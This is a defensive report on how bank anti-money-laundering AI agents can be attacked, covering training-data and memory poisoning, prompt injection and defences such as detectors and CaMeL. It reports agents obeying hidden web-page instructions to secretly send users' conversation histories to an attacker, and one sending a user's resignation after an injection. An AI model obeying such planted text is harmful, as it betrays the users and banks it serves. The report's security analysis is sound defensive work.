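Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the filter much worse. In a small test, it caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't detect the narrower attack, because the damage appeared only when the targeted message arrived. False clearances at a bank give the attacker the same advantage, because they barely affect the system's accuracy on old cases and do their harm when the ring opens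 its next company.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much training data any small group can supply, comparing each new version of the system with the previous one on the same traffic, and keeping a fixed set of known examples that every version must get right. A bank could build its fixed set from cases that ended in a conviction, because those labels don't depend on the agent's judgement. The set will be small and several years old, so it will miss newer laundering methods.

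### Planted records in the agent's memory

Many agents store notes or finished cases and retrieve the most similar ones when they start a new task, so they can learn from old cases without retraining. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) uses a related method for fraud detection, in which a language model judges a transaction by reasoning from past examples. A false record in an agent's store can influence the next investigation immediately.

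In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how an ordinary user could plant such records. The attacker shares an agent with other users and can only ask it questions, not open or edit its memory. The attacker tries to make the agent confuse two things so that, for example, it later answers a question about one patient using another patient's records.

The attacker first asks harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to reveal what other users have asked, which shows the topics its memory covers. The attacker then asks similar questions with a short false statement added, and the agent stores them with its answers. The statement looks like a fact about the data rather than an instruction, so a language model that screens new records for injections usually lets it through.

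The researchers ran four tests on three agents, all of which used GPT-5.4 mini. Success means that a later, innocent question got the attacker's answer:

| Agent's task | Genuine records in memory | Attack questions per target | Success after screening | Success of an older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up patients | about 5,800 | 90 | 75% | 8% |
| Answering questions about medication | about 5,800 | 30 | 91% | 0% |
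| Shopping | 2,000 | 30 | 57% | 0% |
| Writing data-science code | 2,000 | 30 | 63% | 15% |

The planted records made up less than 2 percent of each memory, but the agent retrieved only the three or four records most similar to each new question. In one test on patient records, an average of 2.6 of the four retrieved records were false. Having many genuine records therefore gives little protection if the attacker can predict what people will ask. A defence that compared the retrieved records with one another caught 76 percent of the false ones, but also flagged 45 percent of the genuine ones.

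A launderer would struggle to copy this attack because bank customers don't normally talk to the investigative agent. An employee with access to the agent could do it, and so could a customer if the bank's public chatbot shared a memory with the agent, which is a good reason to keep their memories separate.

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) demonstrates that outsiders can reach an agent's memory through a web page, using a travel chatbot built with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service and Nova Premier model. At the end of each conversation, the service has a model summarise what happened, and it adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later conversations. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

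The researchers hid instructions in a web page and had a user ask the chatbot to read it. The chatbot's reply looked normal because the instructions targeted the summary. In later conversations, the chatbot followed the stored instructions and secretly sent the user's conversation history to the attacker.

The researchers ran this proof of concept with Amazon's guardrails off. Amazon told them that its filter for prompt attacks is effective. Each user also had a separate memory, so the attack could harm only the person who had opened the page.

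Unit 42 had to trick a user into supplying the web address, but an adverse-media agent opens pages about a suspect as part of its job, so a bank's investigative agent could be easier to reach in that respect. Investigators also need to share case files, so giving every customer or employee a separate memory would remove much of the memory's value.

Planted text can be a false claim rather than an instruction. Suppose the agent closes the furniture importer's alert and writes in the file that the foreign buyer is an established wholesaler, a claim it took from the buyer's fake website. Three months later, a second company sends money to the same buyer and sets off an alert. The agent finds the old note and treats it as the bank's finding. It may then close the second alert and add another reassuring note. A third investigation would find two bank records that agree, although both depend on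 the same fake website.

The agent can avoid this by storing the source next to every claim and rechecking it before relying on an old note. "The buyer's website describes it as an established wholesaler" is much safer to store than "the buyer is an established wholesaler".

### Which attacks need inside access

The experiments often give attackers more access than a launderer has. For a bank, a reasonable estimate is:

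| Attack | What it requires | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out payments or adding intermediaries | Accounts, time and people to run them | Any launderer |
| Calculating the best payments to redirect | The payment network and the detector, or a good copy of it | An insider, or someone with stolen data |
| Getting false examples of innocence into the training data | Many similar alerts that the bank wrongly closes | An organised ring |
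| Changing labels directly | Permission to edit case records | An insider |
| Getting a false claim into a stored case | A document or web page that the agent summarises | Any launderer whose alert the agent investigates |
| Planting records by questioning the agent | An account on the agent and a memory shared with investigators | An employee |

Insiders are a realistic threat, and Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees who helped criminals launder money. A corrupt investigator could close the alert, but that leaves their name on the decision. A false record in the agent's memory can influence cases that honest colleagues handle, even after the insider has left the bank.

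## How spammers and card fraudsters adapted to detection

Investigative agents are too new for anyone to know which defences will still work once fraudsters have had years to adapt. But spammers and card fraudsters have been getting around automatic detection for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured some of what it cost them.

### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game. The filter moves first, by learning from past mail. The spammer then finds the cheapest change that gets a message through, and the filter's owner adjusts the filter to expect that change. Each side's best move depends on four quantities, which also exist in an alert investigation:

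| Quantity | For a spam filter | For an investigative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking a feature | Almost nothing, since the filter has the whole message | The fee or delay for a register entry or a carrier's records |
| Defender's cost of a mistake | High for blocking a real message, low for letting spam through | A missed launderer, or an honest customer under suspicion |
| Attacker's cost of changing a feature | An extra word, or a weaker sales pitch | A website, a forged invoice or an old company to buy |
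| Attacker's gain from a wrong verdict | A small chance of a sale | Continued use of the account and the money in it |

The filter in the study was a naive Bayes classifier. Like SpamBayes, it scores each word by how typical it is of spam. It then adds up the scores and blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. Suppose an advertisement for watches scores 4.5 above the threshold, and the spammer has these options:

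| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" | 2.0 | 1 |
| Add "Thursday" | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add "regards" | 1.5 | 1 |
| Replace "free" with a vaguer word | 3.0 | 3 |
| Remove the link to the shop | 6.0 | 15 |

Adding the three words lowers the score by 5.0 at a cost of 3, the lowest cost of any change that gets the message past the filter. Replacing "free" and adding "meeting" also works but costs 4. The spammer adds the three words if getting past the filter is worth 10 to them, but leaves the message unchanged if it is worth only 2.

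The filter's owner can anticipate this. For each incoming message, the improved filter finds the spam messages whose easiest disguise would be this one, and includes their probabilities when estimating the chance that the message is spam. It therefore rates a message with just enough innocent words to pass the original filter as more likely to be spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add or replace up to 20 words per message:

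| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Improved filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Improved filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The recovery from 481 misses to 93 depended on generous assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. When the researchers let the game continue, it never settled. The words that spammers added became common in spam and were no longer signs of legitimate email, so spammers dropped them, and then they became signs of legitimate email again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, both well above that of an ordinary filter.

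### How many innocent words a spammer needs

Real spammers don't know a filter's scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much this lack of knowledge protects the filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

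Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. A spammer who could also send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed far fewer words:

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
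| Compared public texts with spam | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Tested until they had enough helpful words | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Tested to find the most helpful words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

To test words, the spammer first finds the filter's boundary by starting with a message that passes and changing it one word at a time until the filter blocks it. Adding a single word to this barely blocked message then shows whether that word helps spam get through.

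The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but spammers who could send test messages found it easier to beat. It gave some words very large weights, which made it more accurate but also meant that spammers could find words with more influence on its decisions. Banks that choose an agent by its accuracy on old cases could likewise pick one that is easier to fool.

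Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked. Before retraining, the best word list got nearly all the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on disguised messages, the filter blocked about as much spam as it had before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the same word list, and retraining works only if the filter's owner adapts faster than the spammer.

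Banks will find it harder than email providers to keep up with attackers. Email users report missed spam within hours, but a bank may not learn that it wrongly closed an alert until the police call two years later, if it learns at all. Attackers can also feed false labels into the training data.

Lowd and Meek also considered a filter that sometimes gives random answers to confuse the spammer. They rejected the idea because a spammer can repeat each test and average the results. A fraudster with a copy of a language model to practise on can do the same if the model's verdict varies from run to run.

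### Spam inside pictures

In the mid-2000s, many spammers moved their sales pitch into attached images, which left filters that scored words with almost no text to score. Filter developers added software that reads text in images, and spammers responded by tilting the letters and speckling the backgrounds so that people could still read the text but the software couldn't. They also altered a few pixels in each copy so that no two files matched exactly.

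Developers then relied less on reading the text and more on file formats, colours, image sizes, how closely a picture resembled others from the same campaign, and the record of the computer that sent it. This worked better because a spammer has to send millions of pictures, which still resemble one another even though each is easy to distort. A fraudster who gives a bank a single scanned invoice leaves no such pattern.

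### Why spammers could replace a domain but not a bank

Spam filters affect only whether an advertisement arrives, but to make money a spammer also needs a web address, a server, a supplier of goods and a way to take card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) examined this whole chain to find its weakest part. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, identified the businesses behind sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the money.

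Three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. But a service can be easy to replace even when a few companies provide most of it. One Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names, had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. If it had turned spammers away, they could have chosen among about 900 others and bought new domains in bulk for less than a dollar each.

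Merchant accounts, which let a business accept card payments, were much harder to replace. The seller had to find a bank willing to take a risky customer, then wait days or weeks while the bank, a payment processor and the card network made their checks. Some intermediaries offered to speed this up, but the researchers found none that could provide an account in less than five days. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks, but almost all of those moved to another bank already on the list.

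An account closure also cost sellers money they had already earned. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A business that takes $1 million a month would have up to $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it if its account were closed.

### What happened when brand owners went after the accounts

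McCoy and colleagues could test the idea because brand owners and Visa had begun to act on it. A brand owner bought a counterfeit product, which revealed the seller's bank, and complained to the card network. The network could then fine the bank if it kept the seller as a customer. The researchers made 429 successful purchases from 40 sales networks over two years and recorded what happened after a merchant account went out of use:

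| Next purchase from the same seller | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The last row suggests that complaints rarely put a seller out of business immediately. Instead, they forced sellers to change banks, which caused delays and lost them money. The brand owners chose which sellers to pursue, so the two columns don't compare identical sellers.

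Repeated complaints mattered more than any single one. One software company kept complaining about every network that sold counterfeit software and every new account those networks opened. Within weeks, a participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software networks had closed. Nearly all had, but two survived by dropping the company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand.

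Online pharmacies made more money and adapted better. Many disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from about 10 percent to almost 70 percent. Some demanded photo identification or a prescription to keep out undercover buyers. Unlike a spammer's list of innocent words, these checks kept costing the sellers money, because they also drove away real customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of orders now went through.

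Sellers couldn't easily do without card payments either, because their customers wouldn't switch to other payment methods. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When vDOS lost access to PayPal and switched to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch too. The data ends in 2016, and cryptocurrency has since become easier to buy, so this obstacle may be smaller today.

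A launderer's closest equivalent to a merchant account is a bank account in somebody else's name. These accounts don't seem scarce enough to hold launderers back. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, says that its members' data showed 12,438 money mules disrupted in 2025, while reported mule activity rose by 16 percent at nine British institutions. An old company with real staff and years of genuine trade is much harder to replace than one of these accounts.

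### Chip cards and the growth of online fraud

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each payment, so data copied from one payment can't be used for the next purchase in a shop. But a customer who buys online usually just types in the card number, without using the chip.

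The most recent official American figures cover 2023. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed analysed them in February 2026 and compared them with other countries. The table shows fraud per 10,000 spent, in local currency. The American figures are for debit cards, and the others cover both debit and credit cards:

| Cards | In person | Online, by phone or by post |
|---|---|---|
| US, networks such as Visa and Mastercard | 14.2 | More than 19.2 |
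| US, networks such as Star and Pulse | 5.1 | More than 19.2 |
| Australia | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| European Economic Area | 0.7 | 10.3 |

In Europe and Australia, fraud in shops is now rare, and nearly all remaining card fraud involves remote payments. The American results are more mixed. Between 2015, when the US card industry moved to chips, and 2021, counterfeit fraud fell as a share of spending only on networks such as Star and Pulse. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it began to fall only later, reaching 8.0 per 10,000 in 2023. One likely reason is slow adoption, since chips can't stop counterfeiters if shops still accept the magnetic stripe. According to the Kansas City Fed (2025), almost all in-person payments in western Europe, Canada and Latin America in 2022 used a chip in both the card and the terminal, while the United States lagged behind.

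Fraud in remote payments kept rising, and on networks such as Star and Pulse it grew by more than $10 per $10,000 spent between 2021 and 2023. Growth in online shopping can't explain this alone, because the figures are shares of spending. The move to chip cards can't be the only cause either, since the American rate was already rising before 2015. Across all debit payments, total fraud rose from $7.80 per $10,000 spent in 2011 to $17.60 in 2023, according to ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a summary of Federal Reserve data by an association of small banks.

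British banks then tried to protect online payments with one-time passcodes and checks in their apps. The consumer group Which? says these measures deterred card fraudsters only briefly. Cases of remote card fraud rose 13 percent in 2025 to a record 3.2 million, while losses rose 3 percent to £423.5 million, or about £132 a case. Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller purchases to avoid the banks' attention.

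Other criminals now persuade victims to make the payment themselves. Here, too, success against some methods didn't stop others. UK Finance reports that in 2025, British losses from fake invoices, impersonated chief executives and other impersonation scams fell to record lows, but losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs.

Launderers would probably move in the same way. If an agent learns to check furniture invoices against shipping records, a launderer can invoice for consulting or software instead, which leave no shipping records.

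### Paying for good reviews

Fake product reviews are a closer parallel to the evidence that an agent reads, because the seller pays for what looks like someone else's opinion. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back from the seller. The purchase was real, so checking whether the reviewer had bought the product wouldn't expose the fraud.

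When Amazon sellers bought reviews, their ratings and sales rose briefly. After they stopped, their ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the bought reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, and the sellers kept the money from sales made in the meantime.

Governments have since raised the penalties. A US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews since October 2024, with fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Britain followed in April 2025, and its regulator can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. These fines deter established brands more than sellers who can reopen under a new name.

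A shell company could buy customer reviews the same way. Deleting them three months later would not reopen an alert that the agent had already closed, unless the bank looked at the case again.

### When an attack pays

These cases suggest a simple test for any defence. An attack pays when its chance of success, multiplied by the gain, exceeds its cost. Suppose a launderer will make $50,000 if the agent closes an alert, and can prepare a false website, article and invoices for $2,000. With invented but plausible numbers, different defences would change the calculation as follows:

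| Defence | Chance of success | Gain if it works | Expected gain | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| A filter that stops nine attacks in ten | 6% | $50,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| A demand for evidence that is expensive to fake | 30% | $50,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | No |
| A hold on most of the money until a second check | 60% | $3,000 | $1,800 | $2,000 | No |

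The filter stops far more attacks than requiring better evidence does, but the attack is still profitable. It will become more profitable once the launderer finds a way around the filter. A defence lasts if adapting to it is costly on every attempt, or if it reduces the attacker's gain.

A defence needs to burden attackers on every attempt because they can spread the work of a single discovery over many uses. Lowd and Meek's most thorough attack needed almost 69,000 test messages. For a spammer who then sends 10 million advertisements, that is one test for every 145 of them, which adds little work. The same tests wouldn't be worth the effort against a filter that protects only 1,000 mailboxes. Counterfeiters of chip cards can't spread their work this way, because each copied card needs its own secret key.

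Attackers also do better when they can see whether an attack worked. Test messages cut the number of words a spammer needed against the maximum entropy filter from 149 to 9. Card fraudsters get similar feedback, because a shop accepts or declines a stolen number within seconds. A launderer learns less from the bank itself. If the account stays open, the agent may have closed the alert, or an investigator may be secretly preparing a report. The bank loses some of this advantage if it freezes accounts immediately after rejecting a document, because the launderer can then tell which document failed.

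### Where the comparison breaks down

Spam can survive on tiny success rates because each message costs almost nothing to send. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues counted 28 attempted purchases from almost 350 million spam messages. At that rate, even a small extra cost per message could make spam unprofitable.

A launderer may have only one case to win, but may gain far more from it than a spammer gains from one message. If closing an alert would save the launderer $2 million, a 5 percent chance of closing it is worth $100,000. That could pay for an old company, a year of real shipments and a dishonest accountant. Costs high enough to drive out every spammer may therefore stop only small launderers.

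A launderer also risks more than a spammer, because a forged contract can become evidence in a trial, while a blocked email has no further consequences. This risk should deter customers who are not yet under suspicion. It deters a launderer much less once the bank has raised an alert, because they may lose the money anyway if they do nothing.

Because spam is sent in bulk, filters can also compare millions of copies and learn from users' complaints. A bank looking at one carefully prepared case has nothing similar to compare it with. That would change if criminals began to sell a successful method, as they already rent out networks of hijacked computers to spammers. Each launderer would then pay less to use the method, but banks that compared their cases would be more likely to notice the repetition.

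## Filters, model training and limits on what the agent can do

A bank can defend its agent against planted instructions by marking or screening text before the model reads it, choosing a model trained to ignore instructions in evidence, or limiting what the surrounding software lets the model do. Spammers beat good filters once they could send test messages, so the most useful results come from tests in which attackers could also adapt.

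### Marking and screening untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2024, puts retrieved text between special markers or encodes it, and tells the model to treat it only as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text to keep the model on its task. Both are easy to add, and early results looked excellent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated work in areas such as banking, travel and email, standard injections succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time.

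A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads the text before the agent does and estimates whether it contains an injection. Developers train it on known injections and harmless text. It works with any agent, so a bank can add one to a product it has bought.

These defences did well against fixed attacks, which somebody had written without the particular defence in mind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what happens when the attacker adapts. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. They attacked each one with programs that proposed a text, observed the result and revised it, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most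 of the 12. The main results for prompt injection were:

| Defence | How it works | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as data | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the task after the retrieved text | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
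| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |

The defences failed because they were trained to recognise known injections. Many successful injections contained nothing obviously hostile and resembled routine company procedures. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many genuine documents, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and showed them the detectors' confidence scores after every attempt. A bank doesn't show launderers these scores, but anyone can download Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard, so a launderer can get the scores by running them himself.

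Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with a weaker attacker, closer to a real fraudster. This attacker doesn't know which defence is running and learns only how often each text succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the texts and gets just six rounds of revision. Against an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, the success rates were:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
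| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (a model that removes suspected injections) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits on tools, plus a model that looks for conflicting instructions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The choice of model can also make a filter look better than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the fixed attack only 0.3 percent of the time with no defence, so even a useless filter would have scored almost perfectly. A bank that tests a filter should therefore also run the same attacks without it.

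Attacks worked much better when the user's instructions left more of the agent's actions to depend on the documents it read. PIGuard let through 17 percent of tailored attacks when the user specified exactly what to do, but 54 percent when the user gave an instruction like "do the tasks on my to-do list". In the second case, the attacker can write the injection as an ordinary list entry that doesn't look like a command. An alert investigation is closer to the second case, because the evidence determines what the agent should look at next and what it should recommend.

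PIGuard and Protect AI also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. In an investigation, this means losing evidence. If a filter discards a whole page because of one suspicious sentence, a launderer might be able to hide a true report by posting such a sentence in the page's comments.

It is safer to keep the page, withhold the suspicious passage from the model and show it to an investigator. The launderer can then lose money by attempting the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planted instruction has a 5 percent chance of winning the launderer $50,000 and a 30 percent chance of being noticed, in which case the bank freezes $20,000. The expected gain is $2,500 and the expected loss is $6,000, so the attack doesn't pay. If the software silently deletes the instruction instead, the launderer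 can add a line to an invoice for the same expected gain and risk nothing.

### Training models to ignore instructions in evidence

Developers can also train the model itself. In one method, they show it many conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict, and reward it for following the source with more authority. In another, which StruQ and MetaSecAlign use, they put instructions and data in separate parts of the input and train the model to follow only what appears in the instruction part.

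Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried and raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2 to 96 percent. They compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks learned to resist those and little else. Training helped substantially only when it included a search for new attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

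OpenAI now trains its browser agent against successful attacks found by a language model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this model learns to write injections by trial and error. It can test a draft on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed an injected instruction and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

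Anthropic's models show how much resistance has improved, and how much it depends on the task. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*:

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
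| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Later models have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, was Anthropic's most robust model at the time on an outside injection benchmark.

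A score of zero in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample of all those an attacker might try, it would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/129)). Attackers don't choose at random, though. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an attacker that combines techniques already known to work, so the results are weaker evidence about techniques that nobody has found yet.

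None of these tests measured whether a model would recommend closing an alert. A model can also resist instructions and still believe false claims. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A launderer could exploit this with an invoice stating that the compliance department has already approved the buyer.

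Training makes a working injection much harder to find, but once someone has found one, reusing it costs almost nothing. If it succeeds 2 percent of the time and the payout is $50,000, each attempt is worth an average of $1,000 to the attacker, far more than the cost of adding a sentence to an invoice. Retraining can make each injection stop working sooner, as with the spam filters Lowd and Meek studied, but only if somebody notices the injection and reports it to the developer.

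### Whether prompt injection can be solved

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A language model predicts the next token in the same way for every part of its input, so it has no equivalent of a database's parametrised query. He considers the comparison with databases dangerous because it leads programmers to expect an equally complete fix.

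He recommends ordinary software limits on what the system can do, and warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not have a good use for a language model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and other allied agencies co-wrote, likewise advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

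OpenAI reached a similar view in December 2025, when it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the best attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use. One such attack, a friendly work email, succeeded half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such texts because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

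Opus 5's results came later and are better than these statements might suggest. They show that training can stop nearly all known attacks on a particular product. They don't refute David C's argument, which is about guarantees, and the model still failed 2 percent of the time on Gray Swan's broader test. For a bank, what matters in practice is what happens when an attack succeeds, which depends on the software around the model.

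### How CaMeL would handle one alert

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. CaMeL decides what the agent will do before any model reads untrusted text, then tracks where every piece of data came from. The steps below follow the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL.

Suppose an investigator asks the agent to find the buyer's name and registration number in the furniture importer's contract, look the company up in the register, check that it received the money, and record the result in the case file.

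1. A language model called the planner reads the request, but none of the evidence. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the contract, extracts the name and number, searches the register, compares the result with the ledger and writes to the case file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and uses the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from the contract, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the name and number, and the interpreter stores them without showing them to the planner.
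4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. For the company number, the source is a contract that the customer supplied, and the readers are the bank's investigators and the register.
5. Before every use of a tool, a fixed policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or blocks the action. The bank could let the agent send company numbers to the register but forbid it to send anything from the case to an address that it found in a document.

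Suppose the contract contains a note like the one that made the forensic assistant contact a suspect's web address. The note may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't contact anything. The note never reaches the planner, so rewording it can't add a step to the program. It can only make the quarantined model return a wrong name or number.

The last two steps deal with wrong values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which compares CaMeL with newer designs, shows how important these steps are. When CaMeL ran with its policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

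According to the same paper, two attacks succeeded despite CaMeL's checks in the original AgentDojo evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, so the attacker only had to change the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. Three other designs had trouble with the same cases. Rules about where data may go can't resolve these cases, because the user had asked for exactly that data.

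### What the protection costs

CaMeL also withstood Ma and colleagues' tailored attacks, which succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on all five models they tested. But with CaMeL, the agent completed only about a quarter to a half of its ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70 percent. CaMeL reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

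The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers must first describe each tool's output format exactly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, found these descriptions necessary for reasonable performance but considers writing them a modest, one-time job. A bank would also have to rebuild the software that runs its agent, and someone would have to confirm actions that the policy blocks.

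The fixed plan is a more serious problem for an investigation. The planner can write a loop that follows every transfer above a certain amount, but it can't plan for something nobody expected. If a clause in the contract lets the buyer redirect payments to a third company, a program that extracts only the buyer's name and number will miss it. The investigator could ask for a new plan after each discovery, but would then have to describe the discovery to the planner. If the description copies the customer's wording, untrusted text gets into the plan.

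Vague requests cause a similar problem. When the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file. Attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off. A request to "investigate this alert and do whatever is necessary" could lead the planner to write the same kind of program.

### Designs with looser limits

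Other designs are less strict than CaMeL so that the agent remains useful. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent can change its plan as it goes, but it never reads raw documents. It sends a separate worker model to read each one and fill in a form, and ordinary code checks the format before passing the answers back. In tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.78 percent of the time, and the agent completed 64.4 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5 percent without the defence. Wen and colleagues say the design also withstands adaptive attackers.

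Keeping raw text out of the main agent's working memory helps because an instruction that gets in stays there and can influence every later decision. In four-step tasks with no defence, attacks succeeded 61 percent of the time when the injection arrived in the first step and 6 percent when it arrived in the third. An agent that begins an investigation with the payment references therefore reads the customer's text when an injection is most likely to succeed.

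The form keeps out instructions only where its fields are too narrow to hold them, as a date field is. A field for "the customer's explanation" can hold almost anything, including an instruction.

Progent and ROPE restrict what the agent can do rather than what it reads. Progent allows only the tools that the user's request requires. ROPE allows an action to use a sensitive value, such as the account to be paid, only if the value came from the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded at most 11 percent of the time on any type of task, and neither defence lowered the share of completed tasks by more than 7 percentage points.

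A monitor in the computer's operating system can add another layer of defence below the agent. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built one that blocks commands, file changes and network connections that don't fit the user's request. It stopped an average of 74 percent of attacks across four leading models, ranging from 61 to 100 percent depending on the model. However an attacker words an instruction, the agent still has to open the same connection to carry it out.

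Simple designs can also be effective. Unit21's agents leave data gathering to ordinary code, and Doyensec found no usable injection when it attacked them. If a program always runs the same register search and ledger query, planted text can't cancel them, though the bank has to make sure the queries are correct.

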